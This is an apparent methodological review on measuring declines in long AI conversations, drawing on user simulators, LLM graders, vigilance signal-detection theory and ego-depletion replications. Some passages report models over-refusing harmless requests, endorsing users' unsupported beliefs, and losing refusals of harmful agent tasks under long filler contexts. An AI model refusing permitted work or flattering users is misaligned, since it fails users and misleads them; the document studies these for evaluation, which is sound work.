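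In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of user simulator affects the assistant's score. They kept GPT-4o as the customer service agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Readers could easily mistake a gap this large between two assistants for a difference in ability.

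They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With American participants, the success rate was 45.2%. The differences were larger within groups of tasks. Tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that had succeeded in three of the five succeeded 39.0% of the time. The rise from 0% to 30.8% is probably partly a selection effect, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way.

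The reasons for failure also differed between simulated and real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but about 24% of those with real ones. Real customers caused most of the failures in their conversations. A study that uses only simulated customers could therefore overstate how often the agent is at fault.

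User simulators are improving, but even the best have serious limits. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models playing users tend to stay on task but don't write like people. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the paper's test of naturalness in only 10.2% of conversations. Models trained on real users' messages sounded more natural but often wandered or stopped early. A new simulator, trained to stay on task and sound natural, met the paper's standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Its reinforcement training used conversations of at most five user turns, so it may not do as well over fifty.

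A researcher can rule out simulator drift by writing the user's messages in advance, but a script can't react to the agent. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) explains that a scripted "yes" or "that one" may make no sense if the agent has asked a different question. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticizes conversations with pre-written messages as unnatural and shallow.

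ThReadMed-QA's follow-up questions may not fit the conversation the model sees, because patients wrote them in reply to a physician and the model sees its own answer instead. Using the physicians' replies removed this mismatch, but most models did no better, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the decline. Scripts are safest when every message makes sense whatever the model has said, as Serval's records did.

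If the simulated user has to react to the model, researchers can repeat the test with a different simulator and check each of the user's messages against the user's goal. Discarding the conversations in which the user made mistakes would bring back the sampling problem, because long and complicated conversations are more likely to contain such mistakes.

### The grader

Several studies have found that model graders agree fairly well with people. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), the grader and one of the researchers agreed on 74 of 80 comparisons of reply quality in multi-turn conversations. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a grader was 92.67% accurate on 300 answers to questions about long agent runs. The people who labelled those answers could compare them with a reference answer, which is easier than judging a reply from the transcript alone.

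A grader's agreement with people also depends on the type of score. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five human labels for each turn. The grader's agreement with the most common label was 0.93 for a two-way judgement but only 0.63 on a rating scale, and it was lower on items where the people disagreed. All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

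An overall accuracy of 93% doesn't show whether a falling curve is real. Let $q_t$ be the share of replies at turn $t$ that are good, $a_t$ the chance that the grader passes a good reply, and $b_t$ the chance that it passes a bad one. The measured score is then

$$m_t = a_t q_t + b_t(1-q_t)$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout, grading errors can't create a decline, and they shrink the measured size of a real one to $a-b$ times its true size. But if $a$ or $b$ changes with the turn, grading errors can create a decline. Suppose that at every turn 90% of replies are good and the grader passes 20% of the bad ones. If it passes 97% of good replies in the first half of a conversation but only 90% in the second, the measured score falls from 89% to 83%. The grader would still be right about 92% of the time overall, much like the graders in these studies.

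To detect this, researchers have to report accuracy separately for early and late turns, with enough labels for each. In the example, the grader's accuracy falls by 6 points, but with 80 labelled replies split equally between early and late turns, the standard error of the difference would also be about 6 points. In *ObjexMT* (2025), models' accuracy at identifying the aim of a conversation rose from 33% for the shortest quarter of transcripts to 81% for the longest, but the longest quarter included anything over about 4,000 characters, which is only a few pages.

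Munnangi and Savage did not compare their grader, GPT-4o, with physicians' ratings, which they leave to future work. GPT-4o may therefore grade follow-ups more harshly, or less accurately, than first questions, and this could contribute to the drop over the first three turns.

Graders can also be too generous. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the assistant were too high by 18% of the rating scale. Inflating the scores equally at every turn could hide a decline if most scores were close to the maximum, but it would not create one.

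A grader's expectations could also influence its scores if it can see that a reply comes from turn 60 or that a researcher has just inserted a safety reminder. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to hide such reminders from the graders in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They invented nine users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions. The assistant received periodic reminders to stay grounded, a single safety instruction, or neither. They removed the reminders, the system messages and the assistant's reasoning before two GPT models graded the 27 conversations.

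The graders scored how far the assistant had endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic reminders lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Scores with periodic reminders did not differ detectably from scores with the single instruction. Repeating an instruction should help if its effect fades quickly, so this is weak evidence against rapid fading over 12 turns. But the study used only nine invented users and could have missed a modest benefit from repetition. The graders also gave each conversation a single score for all 12 turns, so the scores don't measure whether the assistant got worse during the conversation.

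The masking was incomplete. Liu and colleagues found a classifier could identify the condition from the assistant's remaining text 55.6% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. This doesn't necessarily mean the grades were biased, because an intervention that works will change what the assistant writes, and those changes alone could reveal the condition. Grading the same conversations with and without the reminders visible would test for bias more directly.

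Hiding information can also make a grader less accurate. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), removing the transcript from the grader's input lowered its agreement with human grading from 94% to 90%, even though the grading instructions never mentioned the transcript. That is a difference of only three or four answers out of 93. The paper also reports a much larger grading error. A rule had restricted the model grader to one category of question, so simple text matching had graded all 376 validation items. Correcting this raised measured accuracy in another category by up to 30 points, although the models under test had not changed.

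The corresponding check for a long conversation is to mix replies from all turns in random order, remove the turn numbers and any sign of an intervention, and grade each reply in a fresh context, because a model that grades a whole conversation in sequence builds up a long context of its own. People should then label a sample from the early, middle and late turns without knowing which is which. Hiding the turn is difficult when a reply makes sense only with the preceding conversation, since the length of the transcript reveals the turn. Researchers can avoid this by asking some fixed questions whose answers a program can mark without seeing the conversation.

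## Lower ability or a changed threshold: the lesson of vigilance research

Suppose that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests early in a conversation and 70% later, that the requests are equally difficult, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Or it may tell them apart as well as before, but need stronger signs of harm before it refuses. We can't tell which explanation is right from the refusal rate for harmful requests alone. Psychologists studying people who kept watch for long periods faced the same problem in the early 1960s, and the field still disagrees about the answer.

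### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines were missing some of them, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why. He built a laboratory version of the job, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

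This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth first published on it in 1948. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The recovery doesn't establish the cause of the decline, because a telephone call might either bring an observer's attention back to the clock or make the observer readier to report a doubtful jump.

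Feedback doesn't always help, either. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) asked students to watch for a zero among forward and backward Ds. In two experiments, with 595 and 99 participants, performance declined much less when students saw their score after each block. In a third, with 281 participants at a different university, feedback made no detectable difference. Students who received no feedback got worse in all three experiments.

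The fall in detections is therefore well established, and researchers have found similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, but they disagree about what causes the fall.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) introduce in *Beyond detection rate*, treats each trial as producing some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Signals produce more evidence than non-signals on average, but both vary, so their bell curves overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Reporting a real signal is a hit, and reporting one when there is none is a false alarm. If $H$ is the share of signals reported and $F$ the share of non-signals reported, then

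$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0 because half the curve lies below its middle. A share of 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1, and 2.3% gives about −2.

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means the observer is reluctant to report a signal. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. One with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms also has a $d'$ of 2, but a $c$ of 1. The second observer misses far more signals but is just as good at telling them from non-signals.

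False alarms distinguish the two explanations. If sensitivity falls and the criterion stays the same, hits fall and false alarms rise, whereas a higher criterion alone reduces both. This difference is hard to detect because people on watch rarely raise false alarms, so the rate has little room to fall.

A worked example shows how misleading this floor can be. Suppose that an observer's sensitivity never changes, but the criterion rises during the watch:

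| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True $d'$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| True $c$ | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Hits | 69% | 50% |
| False alarms | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Measured $d'$ if no false alarm occurs in 50 non-signal trials | 2.83 | 2.33 |

With 50 non-signal trials in each period, the observer may well raise no false alarms. Because $z(0)$ is minus infinity, researchers have to replace the zero rate. They usually use $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of non-signal trials, as if half a false alarm had occurred. This gives 1% in both periods, the same value Robison and colleagues substituted for zero rates. Since $z(1\%)$ is −2.33, the early sensitivity estimate is $0.5 + 2.33 = 2.83$ and the late one is $0 + 2.33 = 2.33$. Measured sensitivity has fallen by 0.5, although the observer's true sensitivity has not changed.

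In this example, an observer would raise no false alarms in either period about 23% of the time. The measured $d'$ still falls, from about 2.52 to 2.24, when it is averaged over every possible number of false alarms and the hit rates are taken as exact. Recruiting more participants doesn't remove this bias, and it makes a false result more statistically significant.

More trials per person would help, but it would take about 1,600 non-signal trials to expect even ten false alarms at the later rate. Researchers could also use non-signals that are easier to mistake for signals, or ask observers how confident they are. Confidence ratings separate an unsure "no" from a sure one, which is useful even if the observer never says "yes" wrongly.

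### Sixty years of dispute

Broadbent and Gregory (1963) concluded that observers became more conservative during a watch and that $d'$ did not fall. But hits did not fall either, so their experiments contained no decrement to explain. In the same year, J. F. Mackworth (not the Mackworth who invented the clock test) and Taylor reported that $d'$ did fall. Their observers watched a smoothly moving clock hand for brief pauses. Most versions of the task produced plenty of false alarms, so a floor in the false-alarm rate is unlikely to explain the fall. Mackworth and Taylor also found a decline in forced-choice tests, where observers must choose between alternatives and so can't miss a signal just by being reluctant to report it.

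Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After each flash, observers said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. $d'$ again did not fall. By 1970, Swets and Kristofferson could list more than ten studies that had found no loss of sensitivity, while many of the reports of a loss came from studies that used Mackworth and Taylor's type of clock. They advised researchers to use signals weak enough to keep $d'$ between 1 and 2 and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2%.

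Parasuraman and Davies argued in the late 1970s that whether sensitivity fell depended on the task. In a successive task, the observer must compare each event with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once. They concluded that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with rapid events.

Parasuraman tested this by playing sounds at 15 or 30 per minute. In the simultaneous task, the signal was a tone inside a burst of noise, and in the successive task it was a tone slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that observers became more conservative. Sensitivity declined only in the successive task at the faster rate. Parasuraman estimated sensitivity from confidence ratings, so this loss is harder to dismiss as a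 floor effect.

See and colleagues (1995) then found losses almost everywhere. They combined 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 and found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71. The average fall was 0.74 for simultaneous tasks with rapid sensory events, where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss. They divided each fall by the leftover variation within the time comparison, rather than by the usual standard deviation between people. This leftover variation normally excludes stable differences between people, which makes effects look larger. A meta-analysis also can't remove a bias that most of its studies share, and low false-alarm rates are common in this literature.

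Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that modern vigilance tasks are often too short or too easy to produce enough false alarms, so a more conservative criterion can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people watched a stream of words and responded to names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the non-target words named ordinary objects. For another, some of them were lures, which named animals without four legs. Lures were as common as targets, and people responded to them by mistake more often than they did to objects.

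When Thomson and colleagues included all the words, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only targets with lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity did not fall. This shows directly that the choice of non-signals can determine the conclusion. It is weaker evidence that sensitivity never falls, because the comparison used fewer words and tested one kind of judgement.

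Fraulini and colleagues replied with theoretical, methodological and procedural objections. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier literature, including studies that didn't rely on rare false alarms. A changing criterion alone also can't explain a result in the second experiment by Robison and colleagues. False alarms rose slightly but significantly as hits fell, whereas a more conservative observer should have raised fewer false alarms.

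A rising criterion need not be a failure. An analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea that observers start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of trials that contain a signal. In the worked example, moving $c$ from 0.75 to 1.25 is the right adjustment for someone who expected signals on 13% of trials and discovered that the true figure was 4%. This observer would miss more signals later on and make fewer mistakes overall.

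### Lapses

Another explanation, which researchers raised in 1963, is that the observer may sometimes look away, daydream or fall asleep. The observer reports nothing during these lapses, so hits and false alarms both fall.

Standard formulas also give misleading results when an observer's attention lapses. Suppose the observer from the worked example keeps the early criterion and the same sensitivity, but fails to watch a random 20% of trials and reports no signal on them. Hits fall from 69% to 55% and false alarms from 2.3% to 1.8%. The measured $d'$ falls from 2.5 to 2.2 and the measured $c$ rises from 0.75 to 0.98. The observer appears less sensitive and more conservative, although neither sensitivity nor criterion has changed on the trials they watched.

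Lapses also weaken the best early evidence for lost sensitivity, Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result. In a forced-choice test, someone who wasn't looking has to guess, which lowers the score. The result therefore rules out a changed criterion as the whole explanation, but lapses could still account for it.

To separate the three, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and plotted how often people reported them at each strength. A more conservative criterion moves this curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report it. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people miss even unmistakable signals. They compared early and late performance and found evidence for all three.

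When other researchers applied this method to a large comparison of laboratory and online testing, they found evidence of lapses but no longer found evidence of lower sensitivity. The original analysis had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity using an index called A′, but simulations have shown that A′ can fall when an observer only becomes more conservative. Klein and Feltmate had also reported a small drop in A′ in their own data, from about 0.905 to 0.886, and they now qualify that finding. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies that used McCarley and Yamani's approach found that only the criterion and lapses contributed reliably to the decline in performance.

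Klein and Feltmate conclude that rare false alarms and lapses can each make sensitivity appear to fall, but that this doesn't justify dismissing the loss in every kind of vigilance task. They recommend re-examining which tasks cause a loss, using methods that avoid these errors. Their position seems right. The evidence for a more conservative criterion is much more consistent than the evidence for lower sensitivity, but it comes from many different tasks, and one explanation may not fit them all.

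### Applying the measures to models

Some researchers describe language models in terms borrowed from human attention. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "cognitive fatigue" for a progressive decline, within a run, in instruction following and other measures. The term describes the pattern of decline, and research on humans shows that a pattern like this can have many causes.

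In safety tests, refusing a harmful request counts as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this scoring to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts that told models to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that told them to answer directly where possible, and the difference went in the same direction for all 13 models. Average $d'$ was 2.25 with prompts to answer only when the evidence supports it and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly, but the direction of such differences varied between models. After accounting for differences due to the model and to how explicit the prompt was, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in $c$ but only 8% in $d'$. More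 explicit instructions made models readier to refuse but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's result matters for studies of conversation length, although they did not vary length themselves. If a safety reminder at turn 50 restores the refusal rate, the model may just be refusing more requests of every kind. The three most advanced models in their study answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their estimates are rough.

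Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that a model's sensitivity and its threshold for acting can change separately. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. By adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, they made it more ready to act without significantly changing its sensitivity. In four of 16 models, apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". When the researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant going ahead, this preference pushed those models towards acting. A researcher who uses yes-or-no probes late in a conversation should therefore reverse half of them, in case the model has drifted towards one word.

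An experiment on memory bears more directly on whether performance declines within a run. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 invented pairs of objects and locations. They asked 1,960 questions in one growing context, half about pairs on the list and half about new combinations of the same objects and locations. They repeated this with five sets of material.

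| | First 280 questions | Last 280 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (recognized a pair from the list) | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| False alarms (accepted a new combination) | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy | 91.4% | 67.1% |
| $d'$ | 2.83 | 1.92 |

A test using only pairs on the list would have shown the model improving, but sensitivity, which also accounts for false alarms, fell substantially. The false-alarm rates are far from zero, so the floor effect can't explain the loss. The figures also imply that $c$ fell from about −0.3 to below −1.3, so the model became much more biased toward answering that it had seen a pair. People on watch usually become more reluctant to report a signal.

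That fall in $c$ need not mean that the model lowered its threshold. Cao and colleagues counted an answer as "yes" whenever the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", so the cutoff was fixed. But $c$ measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two kinds of item, so it also changes when the items look more or less familiar to the model. The new combinations probably came to look more familiar because each question mentioned the same objects and locations again. Similarly, Serval's ledger had more false alarms on new codes once there were more old codes to confuse them with. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the number of earlier questions and the length of the context rose together, so their separate effects remain unknown.

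### Refusals in long contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether long contexts change how often agents refuse harmful tasks. They used 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as web search and social media. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler text, usually after the task description, and also ran harmless tasks. To limit the effect of ability, they chose versions of the tasks with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first.

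With random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. Refusal rates were more stable in the other two models. GPT-5 refused often at every length, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed mainly near its maximum context. These results don't fit a general rule that safety weakens with length.

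The two models that changed most also became much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's average score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero.

The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals looks like an improvement in safety, but whether it is one depends on the harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues plot how often models refused these, but they don't state the rates in their discussion or combine them with the harmful refusals to calculate $d'$ and $c$. The table below uses invented rates for harmless tasks to show how much depends on them:

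| | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused (invented) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 5% | 1% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 tokens, possibility A | 40% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 200,000 tokens, possibility B | 40% | 18% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 200,000 tokens, possibility C | 40% | 40% | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The model became much better at recognizing harmful tasks in A, became only more likely to refuse in B, and could not distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones in C. Yet it refused harmful tasks equally often in all three. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A model that has lost track of its task might respond that it can't help, and a grader could count this as a refusal.

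The same missing figure affects their conclusion about ability. They argue that refusals can't fully explain GPT-4.1-nano's lower scores on harmful tasks, because its scores on harmless tasks fell too. But refusing a harmless task also lowers the score, so the argument holds only if the model did not refuse many more harmless tasks.

Grok 4 Fast's results look more like lapses. A model that completes no harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens has stopped working as an agent, at least in this test. It may fail to refuse a harmful task because it isn't responding to the task. Grok's scores on harmful tasks also dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so the fall in refusals did not make it more effective at causing harm. Scoring each run as a refusal, an attempt at the task or neither would show when a model does neither.

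Even with data on refusals of harmless tasks, Grok 4 Fast's change in sensitivity could be hard to measure. Suppose it refused 10% of harmless tasks without filler, and its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 80% to 10%, as in the abstract. For $d'$ to stay the same, refusals of harmless tasks would have to fall to about 0.03%. In 132 runs (44 tasks, three times each), the model would then almost certainly refuse none. The usual correction for a rate of zero would give a $d'$ of about 1.4, down from 2.1, so a pure change in criterion would look like a large loss of sensitivity.

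This problem is common in refusal tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of requests in XSTest, a widely used set that includes harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of requests in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. Sets like FalseReject can serve the same purpose as Thomson and colleagues' lures, because they produce enough false alarms for an increase or a decrease to show.

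The same paper found that a refusal may come from a filter run by the provider rather than from the model. On another set of difficult harmless requests, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate such filters from the models they tested. If a filter reacts to long or strange text, the refusal rate could change with length while the model's behaviour stays the same.

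Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment still comes closest to the design that researchers recommend for human vigilance studies, because it runs harmful and harmless tasks at several lengths. No newer study appears to have placed matched harmful and harmless requests at several depths of a conversation and reported both $d'$ and $c$. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the material for such a study. It contains 263 pairs of agent tasks that differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool or conflicting evidence, so that the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair completely right, and the best of 17 models got 59.5% of pairs right. These tasks mostly test whether an agent recognizes that an action is unjustified, so harmful requests would need their own pairs. Running each pair after short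 and long histories would show whether an agent had become worse at telling the two tasks apart or had only become more or less willing to act.

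## The failed replications of ego depletion

The idea of ego depletion grew partly out of vigilance research. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Roy Baumeister recalls reading that navy personnel watching sonar screens for enemy submarines could not stay attentive indefinitely, even though their lives might depend on it. In 1998 he and his colleagues proposed that acts of self-control, even in unrelated tasks, draw on the same limited supply of something like energy.

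Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm this, but several of the largest later ones found almost no effect. The early experiments had a good basic design that avoids several of the problems described so far, but their results still misled people for years.

### The two-task design

To test ego depletion, researchers randomly assign each participant a demanding or an easy first task. Everyone then does the same second task, which is supposed to require self-control. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) used one of the most popular first tasks, a six-minute video of an interview with words appearing elsewhere on the screen. The researchers told one group to ignore the words and told the other group nothing about them. Both groups then took a difficult memory test. According to the theory,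 if the first group does worse, it is because ignoring the words used up some of its self-control.

A vigilance study compares people's early and late performance on a single task, so practice and boredom can affect the result. The two-task design compares two groups on the same items at the same point in the session. A constant error rate or harder late items can't create a difference between the groups, because these affect both groups equally. The design also tests a bolder claim, that effort on one task harms performance on a different one.

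But the result depends on the easy task as much as on the demanding one, since the easy task might tire people too. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the researchers keep nearly everyone they assigned. For a language model, the equivalent is to ask the same questions after two histories of equal length, one recording hard work and the other easy work.

### From a medium effect to almost none

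A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of ego depletion and found an average effect of $d = 0.62$. $d$ is the difference between the average scores in the demanding and easy conditions, divided by the standard deviation within a condition. An effect of 0.62 means that the average person in the demanding condition does worse than about 73% of people in the easy one.

Carter and McCullough then examined the same studies for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. As Lurquin and colleagues explain, the studies averaged only 27 people per condition. Carter and McCullough estimated that such studies would reach statistical significance about 55% of the time, so about 89 of the 198 tests should have been non-significant, but only 47 were.

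The small samples made this bias especially harmful. With 27 people per condition, $d$ has to be at least about 0.55 to be significant. If the true effect were zero and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published effects would average about 0.65, close to what the meta-analysis found. If the true effect were 0.2, the average would be only slightly higher. A large published average is therefore poor evidence of a large effect when selection is this strong.

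Baumeister thinks it is absurd to attribute hundreds of positive findings to luck, because luck would have produced as many findings in the opposite direction. Selective publication would hide many of those, but his objection still has some merit. If the true effect were zero, only 2.5% of studies would find a significant effect in the predicted direction, so it would take about 6,000 studies to produce the 151 significant results in the meta-analysis. It is hard to believe that researchers ran that many and hid nearly all of them.

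Far fewer studies would be needed if researchers had several ways to analyse each one. With five independent analyses to choose from, the chance of at least one false positive in the predicted direction rises to 12%, and about 1,300 studies would be enough. Lurquin and colleagues give examples of such flexibility from published work on ego depletion. Some researchers reported a *p*-value of .054 as below .05, some added a control variable only after the usual analysis had failed, and some removed a whole group, such as women, after seeing the data. A small true effect would also reduce the number of hidden studies needed, because at $d = 0.2$ about 10% of studies would succeed without any flexibility.

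Carter and McCullough tried to correct for the bias with a method that uses the relation between a study's size and its result. If $SE_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, which is larger for smaller studies, they fit

$$d_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i$$

and take $b_0$, the predicted effect in a study with no sampling error, as the corrected estimate. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, this removed the effect and even reversed its sign. The correction can go too far if small studies have larger effects for a legitimate reason, such as more demanding first tasks, and some researchers dispute the method. New data were a better way to settle the matter.

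Lurquin and colleagues tested 200 people and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They found no effect, but their study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. A much larger replication, with 2,141 people, appeared in the same year. Its organizers, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that 23 laboratories followed a single protocol and that the combined effect was 0.04. All but one of the laboratories had predicted a meaningful effect, so scepticism among the researchers can't explain the result. Only three laboratories found an effect distinguishable from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

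Kathleen Vohs and Baumeister had defended the theory and written the main objections to the 2016 replication. Vohs then led the next large attempt, a study of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks and let the laboratories choose between two procedures. In one, participants crossed out every "e" on a page for seven minutes, then spent eight minutes on a second page, where half of them followed a more complicated rule. The researchers then measured how long everyone persisted at tracing figures, some of which were impossible to trace. In the other, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

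The overall effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also found that the data were about four times more likely under no effect than under an effect of around 0.30. This is good evidence against an effect of 0.30, but weak evidence against one of 0.08.

The effect of 0.06 excludes 1,068 people, 30% of the sample, who met exclusion criteria the team had set in advance. Some of these criteria could make the groups differ despite random assignment. For example, the team removed 83 people for using letters in their stories that were forbidden only in the demanding condition. If those people had weaker self-control, removing them would make the depleted group look better than it was. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

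Baumeister calls one analysis a failure and the other a success, and complains that the journal's editor wanted the successful one in a supplementary file. But their estimates, 0.06 and 0.08, are almost the same. They mean that the average person in the demanding condition does worse than 52% or 53% of people in the other condition.

A failed replication limits how large an effect could be under the conditions tested, but doesn't prove there is none. For these tasks, an effect much above 0.14 is unlikely. A smaller one remains possible but would give the early studies little support, because a study with 27 people per condition has only about a 7% chance of finding even a true effect of 0.14.

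### Did the first task deplete anyone?

A null result doesn't test the theory if the first task, which is meant to be demanding, took little effort. Researchers look for this problem with a manipulation check, usually by asking participants how hard, tiring or frustrating the task was.

In the 2016 replication, participants saw words on a screen and pressed a button for those containing an "e". In the demanding condition, they pressed it only if the "e" was not next to another vowel. Baumeister and Vohs objected that participants had no chance to form a habit first, so they had nothing to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that people under time pressure still have to suppress the urge to respond to any "e" they see. They added that the tasks lasted about as long as those in many earlier studies that found an effect.

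The two sides disagree about who chose the task. According to the magazine Discover, Hagger and Chatzisarantis said they had followed Baumeister's recommendation. Baumeister writes that the organizers rejected every procedure he favoured, and that he had only passed on a colleague's suggestion without knowing much about it.

Dang's (2016) reanalysis of the replication's data, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, provides the best evidence that the task was too weak. The demanding version barely raised reported fatigue ($d = 0.07$, not significant). It raised reported effort, difficulty and frustration, but only effort was above the middle of the scale. Dang also found that people who reported more effort in the demanding condition were slower and less consistent on the second task, while effort did not predict performance in the easy condition. Baumeister takes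 this as a sign that the replication worked for the few people it depleted.

The first of Dang's findings is more convincing than the second.

Nobody assigned people to feel more effort, so those who found the letter task hard may have been slower at tasks of this kind to begin with. The groups did about equally well overall, so if the people who struggled did worse than the easy-task group, those who didn't struggle must have done slightly better than it. Differences in ability would explain both results, while depletion explains only why the people who struggled did worse.

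Vohs and colleagues had much stronger manipulation checks. Ratings of effort and difficulty differed between conditions by 1.64 standard deviations, although fatigue differed by only 0.24. The two procedures make an awkward comparison for the theory:

| First task | Difference in rated effort ($d$) | Effect on the second task ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing out letters | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Writing without "a" or "n" | 3.09 | 0.01 |

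The writing task, which people found far more effortful, had no visible effect afterwards. But each first task was paired with a different second task, so the writing task may have depleted people without the estimation test detecting it. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this is likely. The estimation test awards points for typical answers, based partly on a sample of 113 people, and was originally designed to help identify conditions such as dementia. Englert and Bertrams see no reason why a few minutes of self-control should affect it. They would have preferred to pair each first task with both second tasks.

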